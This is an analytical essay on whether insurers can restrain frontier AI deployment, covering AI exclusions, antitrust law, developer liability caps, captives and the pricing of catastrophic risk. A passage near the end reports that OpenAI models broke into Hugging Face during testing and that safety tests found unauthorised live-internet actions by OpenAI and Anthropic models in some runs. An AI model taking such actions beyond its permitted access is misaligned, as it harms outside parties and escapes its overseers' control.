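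Some established insurers also now address AI in their ordinary products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask customers set questions about how they govern their AI before offering cover. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has tested a policy for claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, misused their likeness or harmed their reputation.

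In October 2024, the insurer AXA XL added generative AI coverage to its cyber policy. The addition covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own models, not to those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that an insurer can check training data and testing much more easily when the customer controls the model. On that reasoning, frontier developers should be the easiest customers to inspect, but they are also the customers whose possible losses most exceed the coverage limits insurers offer.

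### What frontier developers have bought

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. The report relied on people familiar with the policy, whose exclusions and price are not public. That is less than a third of the $1 billion of pollution cover that oil companies usually expect a single tanker to carry. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

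Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, its largest known claim and five times the limit of a policy of that size. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. Both could be right if insurers paid part of it.

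Anthropic said more about its cover in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company believes a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

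Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omissions. Anthropic's warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the company's insurance, since Anthropic knows its coverage limits and had little reason to understate them to investors.

In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or restrict a model, or decide not to release it, if its evaluations or monitoring showed that more testing was needed, EconoTimes reports. That decision depends on the company's own view of the model. Anthropic had already told investors that its insurance might be inadequate, and it was still releasing models.

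Anthropic can do so because it has about $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than 400 times the limit reported for OpenAI's policy. The filing shows a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's share value rose, and calculates a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period. Not all of the $131 billion is available for claims, since Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Still, it could pay another $1.5 billion settlement without an insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captive insurers, which would formalize such a reserve.

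Directors' and officers' cover may give insurers more influence. A listed company faces shareholder lawsuits whenever its share price drops sharply, and experienced directors are reluctant to serve without protection. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses rising costs for this cover. An underwriter could use the policy to ask about a planned release, but it covers claims against the company's leaders and would not cover most harm to the public.

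### How an AI exclusion differs from a sea-area listing

A new sea-area listing can take effect in existing policies in about two weeks, but a liability insurer alarmed by a new AI model usually has to wait for renewal, because American states generally restrict an insurer's right to cancel a business policy partway through the year. A developer can release several models during that wait. The ISO endorsements became available on 1 January 2026, so an annual policy that began the day before could run through almost all of 2026 without one. By July, lawyers still could not say how many insurers would use them.

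A listing is also more precise. The committee defines an area by coordinates and national waters, so an owner can check a chart to see whether the ship will enter it. CG 40 47 applies to a whole technology, so a law firm that summarises documents with an established model falls into the same class as a company that gives a newly released agent control of its payments. The form does not distinguish between models, so it gives a developer no reward for delaying a dangerous one or adding safeguards to it. An insurer could exclude a named model by endorsement until an outside body had tested it. That would be much closer to a listed area, but neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's wording works that way.

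The third difference is that a shipowner can buy cover back, with roughly the same limit as before, by paying the additional premium. A business that loses AI cover from its general liability policy has no standard premium it can pay to restore it. It can look for an insurer that has not adopted the exclusion, or buy a specialist policy, which may have a different trigger. A $25 million limit may be enough for a small company, but a large one that used to have several hundred million dollars of silent cover cannot replace it at the limits specialists advertise.

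The AI exclusions therefore take effect more slowly than a listing, are less targeted, and are harder to reverse by paying. They could discourage many ordinary uses of AI, but they would be a poor way to hold back one particular release.

### Shared forms and competition law

When many insurers adopt the same exclusion, a customer has fewer alternatives. In most industries, competitors who agreed to refuse the same terms could face an antitrust suit. Insurers have more freedom because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. One reason for the exemption is that a small insurer could not estimate its losses from its own records, so insurers need to pool claims data and use comparable wording. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

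The Supreme Court considered what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), which concerned the same ISO forms that insurers are now amending for AI. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs had accused American insurers, London reinsurers and ISO of conspiring in the 1980s to narrow general liability cover. The insurers allegedly wanted to end pollution cover and to sell claims-made policies in place of policies that paid for past harm whenever the claim arrived. The plaintiffs alleged that when ISO's new forms did not go far enough, the insurers persuaded reinsurers to threaten to withhold reinsurance until ISO changed the forms.

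Justice Scalia, writing for the majority on this point, explained the distinction with the story of Captain Boycott, the land agent in Ireland after whom boycotts are named. If his tenants had only agreed not to renew their leases until he cut the rent, they would have been bargaining jointly over the leases. But they also refused to sell him food, which had nothing to do with the leases. Similarly, reinsurers that refused to reinsure policies written on the disputed form were not boycotting anyone, because a policy's wording directly affects the reinsurer's risk. They could be boycotting an insurer if they refused all its business because it used the form. The court found that some allegations met this test and let those claims continue, including against the London firms. The defendants settled in 1994, so no court decided whether the conspiracy had taken place.

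The AI forms look safer on the known facts, because ISO made them optional and insurers that separately choose the same form have not necessarily agreed on anything. AIG's decision to get approval without using it suggests that at least one large insurer is deciding independently.

Insurers would face more legal risk if they jointly tried to stop a release. Suppose the main liability insurers agreed not to cover claims arising from a new model until its developer had completed certain tests. They could argue that they had only settled the terms of the relevant insurance, and the exemption might protect them if state regulation applied to that cover. Refusing to insure the developer's offices and data centres as well, in order to force a delay, would be their strongest collective threat but a riskier one, because they would be using unrelated business as leverage, much as the tenants did with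 food.

### Whether lack of cover has stopped any deployment

CSIS calls insurance "the most important de facto regulator of U.S. AI deployment". It argues that insurers have often disciplined new technologies before legislators could. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law across much of the country. Car insurers paid for the crash tests that changed how manufacturers built cars. CSIS argues that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing cover without offering it back on safer terms.

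The evidence that insurers are withdrawing AI cover consists mainly of filings and approvals, and CSIS expects the effect to come at a later round of renewals. CSIS also cites a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey shows demand for insurance, but neither it nor the filings and lawsuit counts that CSIS cites identify a company that gave up a project because it could not get cover. Businesses adopted generative AI very quickly during the same years, most of them under policies that never mentioned it.

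Exclusions may have changed some companies' plans even though there are no known examples, because companies rarely announce products they decided not to build. A manager who hears from a broker that AI will complicate the next renewal may quietly choose something else. Smaller companies would be most likely to do this, because their customers ask for proof of insurance and their assets could not cover a large claim. Surveying brokers about which clients changed their plans after an exclusion would be more useful than another count of filings.

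CSIS's account of cyber insurance also weakens its case. CSIS first argues that underwriters' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice because federal law was too slow. Later it accepts much of a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. CSIS concludes that insurers "priced risk without disciplining it". If so, cyber insurance, the most recent precedent, is a large market that did little regulating.

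A developer and a government have each restricted frontier models without needing an insurer to refuse cover. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. The US government later used export controls to restrict two more of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

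## Who can refuse an AI system that has no insurance

A company that loses its AI insurance can keep operating unless someone else stops it. In shipping, the mortgage lender, the charterer and the port can each refuse an uninsured ship. Among the parties that could play a similar role in AI, only business customers are known to ask suppliers to carry AI-specific insurance, and those suppliers are mostly much smaller than the frontier developers.

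### What business customers ask of their suppliers

Large organisations have long asked suppliers for proof of insurance. The University of Illinois System's *Determine Minimum Insurance Requirements for Vendors* sorts contracts into three risk tiers, and for the riskiest, staff must obtain the insurance certificate before anyone signs. But the rule applies only "where possible and financially feasible". San Francisco State University's *Insurance for Buying* asks for a certificate and an endorsement that adds the university to the supplier's policy. Both rules apply to suppliers whether or not they sell AI.

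Demands for AI cover are more recent. Dawson (2026), in *Covering AI*, reports that Fortune 1000 companies are requiring it in supplier contracts, often with limits above 10 million (presumably dollars) per claim. One Fortune 100 company's clause lists discrimination, hallucinations, copyright infringement and regulatory penalties, and lets the customer decide how much cover is enough. The suppliers facing these demands include a video-generation platform with about $200 million in revenue and several makers of hiring software, the largest with more than $3.5 billion. Dawson works for Armilla, which sells this kind of cover, and his examples come from contracts Armilla has seen, so they show that the clauses exist but not how common they are.

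A supplier can usually meet a demand of this size, since specialist insurers offer $25 million to $50 million in coverage per customer. If they all turn the supplier down, it may lose the sale. OpenAI's reported $300 million policy is many times what the clause requires, so the clause puts much less pressure on a frontier developer.

A supplier's insurance certificate is weaker proof of cover than a ship's. Hospital contracts often require several kinds of cover and notice of any cancellation, but Health IT Answers' *What Health Systems Learn Too Late About Vendor Insurance* warns that these protections depend on endorsements to the supplier's policies. A certificate mainly lists policies and limits, so a supplier could present a valid one for a general liability policy that excludes generative AI. Victims of a spill can also claim directly against the insurer that issued the ship's blue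 card, whereas a supplier's certificate generally gives an injured patient no such right.

The contracts Dawson describes can also delay AI deployment when no insurer is involved. Suppliers need the customer's written approval to deploy or update an AI system, and the customer has thirty days to review new technology or a new outside AI provider. A supplier that wants to switch to a newly released frontier model might therefore have to wait a month.

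### Lenders, investors and cloud providers

A bank that lends against a ship requires war risk insurance because it loses its security if the ship sinks. A lender to an AI developer might hold chips or a data centre as security. That lender has an obvious reason to require fire insurance on the building, but less reason to require liability insurance for what the model does, because a lawsuit would not destroy the chips or the building. No published loan terms are known to require a frontier developer to carry AI liability insurance.

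Investors could require insurance before they invest, but it would protect little of what they have at stake. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and a $300 million policy would equal about 0.2% of that. People who buy Anthropic's listed shares will also have little power to demand more cover. The company has said that a share held by its co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial stake will choose a majority of the directors.

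Cloud providers could stop a model faster than any of these parties, because it runs on their machines. That makes them the nearest equivalent of an oil terminal. But there is no public evidence that they ask developers for AI liability cover, and the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have reasons not to, because they sell computing to the leading developers and have invested in them. Microsoft and Google also promise to protect their own AI customers against copyright claims, as CSIS notes, so they have taken on some of the liability themselves to win business.

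### Directors and regulators

Directors have a personal interest in insurance because shareholders can sue them individually. Abrams (2025) describes how this risk could spread beyond AI developers. After Anthropic's copyright settlement, authors might sue companies that use Claude, and shareholders might then accuse those companies' directors of failing to oversee AI use. According to CSIS, insurers are also filing AI exclusions for directors' and officers' policies. A board that lost this cover might well postpone an AI project. However, no director is known to have resigned over missing AI cover, and no published figure shows how much cover directors want.

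Regulators could refuse uninsured AI systems, as flag states and ports refuse uninsured ships, but at present they seem to require other things. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the main state laws on frontier developers, rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside audits. None of the three appears to require liability insurance, and a CSIS paper on insurance that discusses the New York and Illinois laws mentions no such duty.

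| Party at sea | Nearest AI counterpart | AI cover it asks for | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a ship mortgage | Lenders and investors | None known | Weak, because a lawsuit leaves the lender's security intact |
| Charterer or oil company | Business customer | Often more than 10 million per claim | Strong for small and medium-sized suppliers, weak for frontier developers |
| Cargo insurer | The business customer's own insurer | None, but it may exclude AI | Can deter a customer at renewal |
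| Oil terminal | Cloud provider | None known | Could stop a model at once, but has little reason to |
| Captain and crew | Directors | Personal cover, with no published amount for AI | Uncertain, and strongest when a company needs new directors |
| Flag state and port state | State AI regulators | None apparent in the three laws | No insurance check at present |

### Who pays under the developers' standard terms

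The frontier developers' contracts leave most of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the twelve months before the event. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, lists exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. According to the clause ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic's terms also cap liability at twelve months of fees, and they exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses.

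Suppose a mortgage lender pays $300,000 a year for a model, then loses $20 million because the model misreads thousands of applications. Under such a cap, the lender can recover at most $300,000, or 1.5% of its loss. The insurance broker Edgewood Partners Insurance Center (2026) warns that AI suppliers often provide their systems "as is", without promising that the output is correct, so the lender may recover nothing.

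Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to indemnify API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer knew or should have known that it was infringing. Anthropic introduced a similar promise in late 2023. It excludes customers who break the usage rules, and users of free AI products generally get no such protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

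OpenAI's cap does not apply to indemnities, so a customer facing a $20 million copyright claim might be able to pass all of it to OpenAI. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. An insurer covering a frontier developer therefore has a particular reason to ask about training data and copyright. But the customer still bears most of the cost if the model contributes to an injury, a discriminatory hiring decision or a fraud.

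The liability caps in a developer's terms bind only people who accepted those terms. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million because an AI-generated search summary falsely said the company was facing a state lawsuit. A patient or a hacked company could likewise sue a developer for far more than a year's fees. But the business that used the model is often easier to sue, because it dealt with the victim and made the decision that caused the harm.

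That business has few ways to pass the cost back. CSIS finds that even very large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from. The business's own technology errors and omissions policy, if it has one, probably will not pay either. The law firm Honigman explains that this insurance is for companies that sell technology, and a bank using someone else's model is only a buyer. The bank has to rely on its other policies, which insurers may now amend to exclude AI.

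Pressure from insurers therefore reaches business users first. They can stop using AI, accept the risk or require their suppliers to insure it. Riedenstein notes that small European companies could lose the most, because they usually adopt AI built by others and may be unable to pay for cover. A frontier developer loses money only if these customers buy less from it.

That indirect loss could still be large. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If exclusions cost it a tenth of that, it would lose $1.6 billion in six months, slightly more than its copyright settlement. A loss that large would require many insurers to exclude the same model at about the same time, and their customers to stop using it rather than go without cover. An exclusion for all generative AI would not give the developer a reason to hold back a particular model, because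 its safer models would lose customers too.

### Proceeding without an outside insurer

The simplest alternative to insurance is for the company to pay claims from its own money. Anthropic can do this on a large scale, and Semafor put OpenAI's fundraising at $60 billion, 200 times the highest reported limit of its AI policy. An insurer's refusal may matter little to a company this rich. Meta has kept its platforms open even though, according to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of its insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

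A captive makes this self-insurance more formal and can buy reinsurance for part of the risk. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s, according to CSIS. A captive can also help when customers want a certificate. If they insist on a licensed insurer, the developer can pay one to issue the policy and have the captive reinsure it. That insurer will usually want collateral, because it must pay the claim if the captive cannot.

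Outside insurers regain some influence only if the captive needs them to take on some of the risk. A reinsurer can then ask for tests or refuse to cover a new model, but a captive that keeps the whole risk answers only to its owner. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to regulate frontier developers without government intervention, and for that reason would bar pure captives from satisfying any insurance requirement.

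A developer can also use a model inside the company, where no customer can ask for an insurance certificate, and still harm outsiders. OpenAI was only testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, which had no contract that would have let it require OpenAI to carry insurance. Hugging Face later asked for $100 million in computing for community defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide when CSIS published its paper. CSIS also notes that in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions on the live internet by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Insurance checks at the point of sale would come too late to affect this kind of testing.

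Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without continuing to buy access, and the developer may never know who they are. A hospital that runs its own copy still needs its ordinary insurance, so its insurers can influence what the hospital does. They may find its system easier to inspect than one that runs on a developer's servers. But insurers cannot influence a user who has no insurance.

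Developers can also release a model from a country where insurance is easier to get, and China is trying to make it easier there. CSIS reports that on 2 March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. They named AI as a priority and called for specialised products and a national system of risk reserves, with pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The state wants insurers to speed adoption by reducing its cost.

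The evidence only weakly supports CSIS's inference that Chinese companies do not have the difficulty getting cover that American ones do. Technology insurance premiums in China reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the industry as a whole, but that growth came before the guidelines and included much besides AI. The figures also give little indication of how large an AI claim Chinese insurers would pay. Chinese companies may also need less liability cover, since CSIS notes that insurers there face few lawsuits.

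Some customers could still refuse a developer that has foreign insurance. An American hospital could reject a Chinese supplier's insurance certificate, just as a European port can reject a Russian tanker's. But members of the public don't check for insurance when they open a foreign chatbot.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic agent

Suppose a start-up offers a hospital an agent that reads scans and drafts diagnoses, for $400,000 a year. The agent runs on a frontier model, and the start-up pays the model's developer $1 million a year to use it for all its customers. The hospital wants the start-up to carry $10 million of AI insurance. These figures are assumptions, but the $10 million limit is close to those Dawson describes.

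Insurers can stop this purchase by declining to cover the start-up, because a careful purchasing office will then turn it down. The start-up has few assets, so its promise to compensate the hospital is worth little without insurance. Hospitals may want that promise to be broad, and ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* predicts that they will ask suppliers to cover lawsuits and penalties that result from biased output. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* finds that most AI suppliers explicitly disclaim promises about accuracy.

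An insurer that uses AIUC-1 could also make cover conditional on the start-up passing the standard's quarterly outside evaluations. The start-up would then have a direct reason to fix the agent's weaknesses, because it could not sell to the hospital without cover. The hospital's refusal to buy an uninsured agent is the closest AI equivalent of a port refusing a tanker, although the hospital, unlike a port inspector enforcing a convention, can waive the rule.

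Now suppose the hospital buys the agent, the agent misses tumours in several patients, and the hospital settles their claims for $12 million. If the start-up has agreed to reimburse the whole amount, its insurer pays up to $10 million. The start-up can recover at most $1 million from the developer under the twelve-month cap, and only if it has a valid claim. That leaves at least $1 million for the start-up to pay, or for the hospital if the start-up goes bankrupt.

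When the hospital renews its own malpractice insurance, the insurer could exclude diagnoses made by AI, or cover them only if a radiologist also reads every scan. The hospital would probably accept that condition or switch the agent off. If the start-up's insurer cancelled its policy during the year, the notice required by the contract would give the hospital a reason to suspend the agent immediately.

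This would barely affect the frontier developer. Even if the start-up closed, a developer the size of Anthropic would lose $1 million in annual fees, or about 16 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026.

### A developer launches a frontier model

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a new model and plans to release it publicly. Its engineers may have already used the model for months without any outside insurer's consent. After the release, people who use the chat application do not ask about insurance, and programmers accept the capped terms when they sign up. The three state laws may require the developer to publish documents, but apparently not to show an insurance policy.

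The developer's own liability insurer has little leverage over the deployment date. It usually has to wait for the policy renewal to act, and a developer with tens of billions of dollars can deploy without the cover.

An insurer's best opportunity to influence a launch is probably the directors' and officers' policy, especially if it comes up for renewal while the company is selling shares. The underwriter could charge $50 million more unless the company gets outside tests of the model. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $630 million a week. If waiting a week for the tests cost a company of that size a tenth of a week's revenue, it would lose $63 million, more than the extra premium. Anthropic has told investors that delaying a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, EconoTimes reports. The company could also replace some of the cover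 with a captive, an insurer it owns. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has allowed captives to provide directors' insurance since 2022.

Some large business customers will ask for a certificate of insurance. A developer with a few hundred million dollars of cover can provide one for the amounts Dawson reports. Insurers could have more effect by excluding the new model by name from the policies of customers such as banks and hospitals, which might then keep using an older model. Most of these exclusions could only be added as policies came up for renewal over the following year. They could slow the model's spread among businesses, but the public would have had access since launch.

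## Pricing a frontier model without a loss record

An insurer would need a reason to think a new model is more dangerous than those it already covers before excluding the model by name or charging more for it. War underwriters make that kind of judgment about a stretch of sea within days, but insurers lack most of the numbers they need to price a frontier model.

### The parts of a premium

A premium consists of the expected loss and a margin for uncertainty, expenses and profit. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. A cyber policy usually costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit each year, and a technology errors and omissions policy costs 0.3% to 3%.

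After talking with insurers, Trout expected a much higher price for a frontier developer's catastrophic risks, about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Even at that price, a few specialist insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, and the market would probably fail much above $500 million. A $300 million policy, the size reported for OpenAI, would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If expected claims made up 40% to 60% of that, the insurer would expect to pay the full limit once every 17 to 42 years. More likely, nobody has an estimate of expected claims, and most of the price is margin.

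To price a frontier model well, an underwriter would need a unit of exposure. War insurers can count voyages and nuclear insurers can count reactor-years, but a frontier model has no obvious equivalent. A year of operation, a million users or a billion agent actions would each give a different price. The underwriter would also need to know how often serious harm occurs per unit, how much the harm costs, and how much of that cost a court would make the developer pay. Trout finds virtually no relevant case law or loss data. The price also depends on the chance that one fault will produce many claims at once, which affects how much capital the insurer must hold.

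### Berliner's criteria and the underwriters' opinions

Insurers often use Baruch Berliner's nine criteria from the 1980s to judge whether a new risk is insurable. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI.

| Type | What the insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Losses that occur at random | Without good validation, chance failures look like systematic ones |
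| Actuarial | A manageable maximum loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Actuarial | A moderate average loss | Misinformation or fines could make a typical incident expensive |
| Actuarial | Losses frequent enough to estimate | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Actuarial | Little hidden information | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and the customer's controls |
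| Market | An adequate, affordable premium | A large margin could price out small businesses |
| Market | Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Societal | Consistency with public policy | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The Geneva Association gave each insurability criterion one of three ratings, the worst being a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. All the criteria with the worst rating are actuarial. In a summary published with the report, the Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. It also gives the number of other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another.

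CSIS's substitution of missing frequency data for a high average loss matters because time and record-keeping can supply the data, but better measurement would not lower the average loss. CSIS's version makes the problem look easier to solve by collecting data, and its first recommendation is an incident database. The Actuary's *AI Insurability* is closer to the original because it expects a significant average loss per incident, and it finds little history from which to model one.

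The Geneva Association's ratings, which it describes as a basis for discussion, cover businesses that use generative AI. Those businesses may well produce enough small claims for insurers to estimate how often losses occur. The frequency criterion is much harder to meet for a developer's catastrophic risks, because a good sample would require many catastrophes.

Underwriters at Lloyd's have also been relying on opinion. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, to a survey that described 65 ways AI might cause an insured loss. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little information on how clients use AI and have few claims to learn from. Only four scenarios reached the six-answer threshold for reporting.

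Of the survey's four scenarios, bad professional advice scored highest for overall impact, at 10.7 out of 25 (the association also gives the score as 10.4), and a product recall scored lowest, at 4.6. For professional advice, 58% of respondents thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. That was probably 11 people, since the published percentages fit a group of 19. Across the survey, only 18% of responses called clients' risk management inadequate. These underwriters evidently did not regard everyday AI use as uninsurable. None of the scenarios involved a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so the survey is of little help in pricing that risk.

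### What a record without losses allows

Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for five years without causing a catastrophe, and one of them asks for $2 billion of cover. The insurer has 25 developer-years of experience with no losses. If each developer has an annual probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and all developer-years are independent, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − *p*)²⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3%. This is the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, because any higher probability would produce a loss-free record less than 5% of the time.

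If every catastrophe used up the limit, the expected loss could range from near zero to about $226 million a year. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 60% of the premium goes to claims.

| Annual probability | Chance of 25 clean developer-years | Expected annual loss | Annual premium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98% | $2 million | $3 million |
| 1% | 78% | $20 million | $33 million |
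| 5% | 28% | $100 million | $167 million |
| 11.3% | 5% | $226 million | $376 million |

The highest premium is more than 100 times the lowest, but both are consistent with the clean record. An underwriter who chooses between them relies on judgment about the technology.

More years of data lower the upper limit only slowly. Reaching 1% would take about 300 loss-free developer-years, or 60 years for five developers. The calculation also treats a model from five years ago as evidence about the models on sale today. If only the latest year is relevant, the insurer has five developer-years of data, the upper limit rises to 45%, and the expected loss could be as high as $900 million.

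A war underwriter can do the same calculation with far more data. At JMIC's average of 138 ships a day, 966 ships would pass through the Strait of Hormuz in a normal week. If none of them were hit, the upper limit on the risk per passage would be 0.31%, fairly close to the 0.15% to 0.2% that brokers quoted for the Gulf just before the war. That calculation fails as soon as a government decides to attack ships. But most ships broadcast their positions, security centres publish reports of attacks, and the agreed value of the ship caps the hull loss. Within days of the first attacks, underwriters could compare the number of ships hit with the number that had passed. A dangerous failure at an AI developer may happen on the company's own servers, where its insurer cannot see it.

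### Building a price from causes

Trout explains that insurers entering a new market prefer to sell small policies and learn from the claims what the risk costs. The modest limits on today's specialist AI policies fit this pattern. Waiting for claims is impractical if the first one could be ruinous, so insurers usually either avoid catastrophic risks or model their causes. Hurricane insurers, for instance, simulate storms that have never happened and estimate the damage to the buildings they cover.

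An insurer could price a frontier model without a loss record by modeling a catastrophe as a chain of events. Suppose a catastrophe requires an attacker to try something, the model to help despite its safeguards, the attack to work, and the defenders to fail to contain it. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If each step has a 20% chance, the chance is 16 in 10,000. A seemingly small error at each step would therefore change the estimated loss by a factor of 16. The chain is still useful because it links the price to precautions. A safeguard that halves the chance of the model helping would halve the expected loss from this scenario, so an insurer could justify a discount for it.

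*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes routine exercises in which one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then produce the next story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

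In the proposal's mathematical model, each type of catastrophe *k* has an average yearly frequency λₖ and an average loss ξₖ. The expected yearly loss is the sum of λₖξₖ over all types. An insurer that relies on history includes only catastrophes that have already happened, so for frontier AI the sum is zero. Writing a new scenario adds a term to the sum. The sum still omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate this kind of uncertainty.

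The idea of using a scenario to price AI risk comes from an exercise that the US terrorism insurance programme sets for insurers. Insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and were given the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. They could then look up which buildings and employees they covered in the affected area. But the exercise was mainly about losses, and an AI scenario would also need a probability, which is harder to estimate. Even the losses would be harder to work out, since insurers often do not know which clients use AI.

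Adding up scenarios works only if they do not overlap, because otherwise the insurer counts the same catastrophe twice. Vivid detail can mislead, since each added detail makes a scenario less probable but may make it more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent, and expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. They base this on the mathematical model. Showing that the underwriters' probabilities were accurate would require actual catastrophes, or at least a long record of near misses.

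### Insurers' record with rare disasters

The most encouraging precedent in Trout's review is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at one in 20,000. A 1992 study based on what had happened at reactors found the insurers' estimate more accurate. However, premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have charged as if accidents were common because they did not know how rare they were.

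American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, can also distinguish between customers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those with worse ratings, and its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. Its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957, despite decades of profitable business.

Insurers' experience with COVID-19 depended on the type of policy. Life insurers had modelled epidemics, and some countries required them to hold capital for one. They came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

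American insurers priced terrorism badly before 11 September 2001, usually including it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers now use terrorism models, which underwriters consider highly uncertain but better than nothing.

Trout's account probably overstates how well cyber insurance has performed. The NotPetya attack in 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums that year. One reason is that some of the largest claims, including one for $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, fell on property policies. Cyber insurers also exclude many catastrophes or set low coverage limits for them. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this rise to the pandemic and therefore counts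 it as a failure to foresee pandemics.

Trout concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well once they know it exists, and fail when it has never occurred to them. But terrorism was a known risk before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers had failed to foresee how large an attack could be. They could make the same mistake with AI, because people have discussed AI catastrophes for years without agreeing on how much one would cost.

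### Who could inspect a frontier developer

Insurers would need someone to check the facts that go into a scenario, such as whether a safeguard works. In shipping, classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV do much of this checking. They survey a ship during construction and at intervals afterwards, and cargo insurers' standard terms rely on their approval. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so the society has a reason to be lenient. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts found that RINA, the society that had certified the ship, was among those responsible for the pollution.

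The arrangement survives partly because a large classification society certifies thousands of ships and can withstand losing one owner. Port inspectors also check the same ships, so a society that approves too many bad ones risks its reputation.

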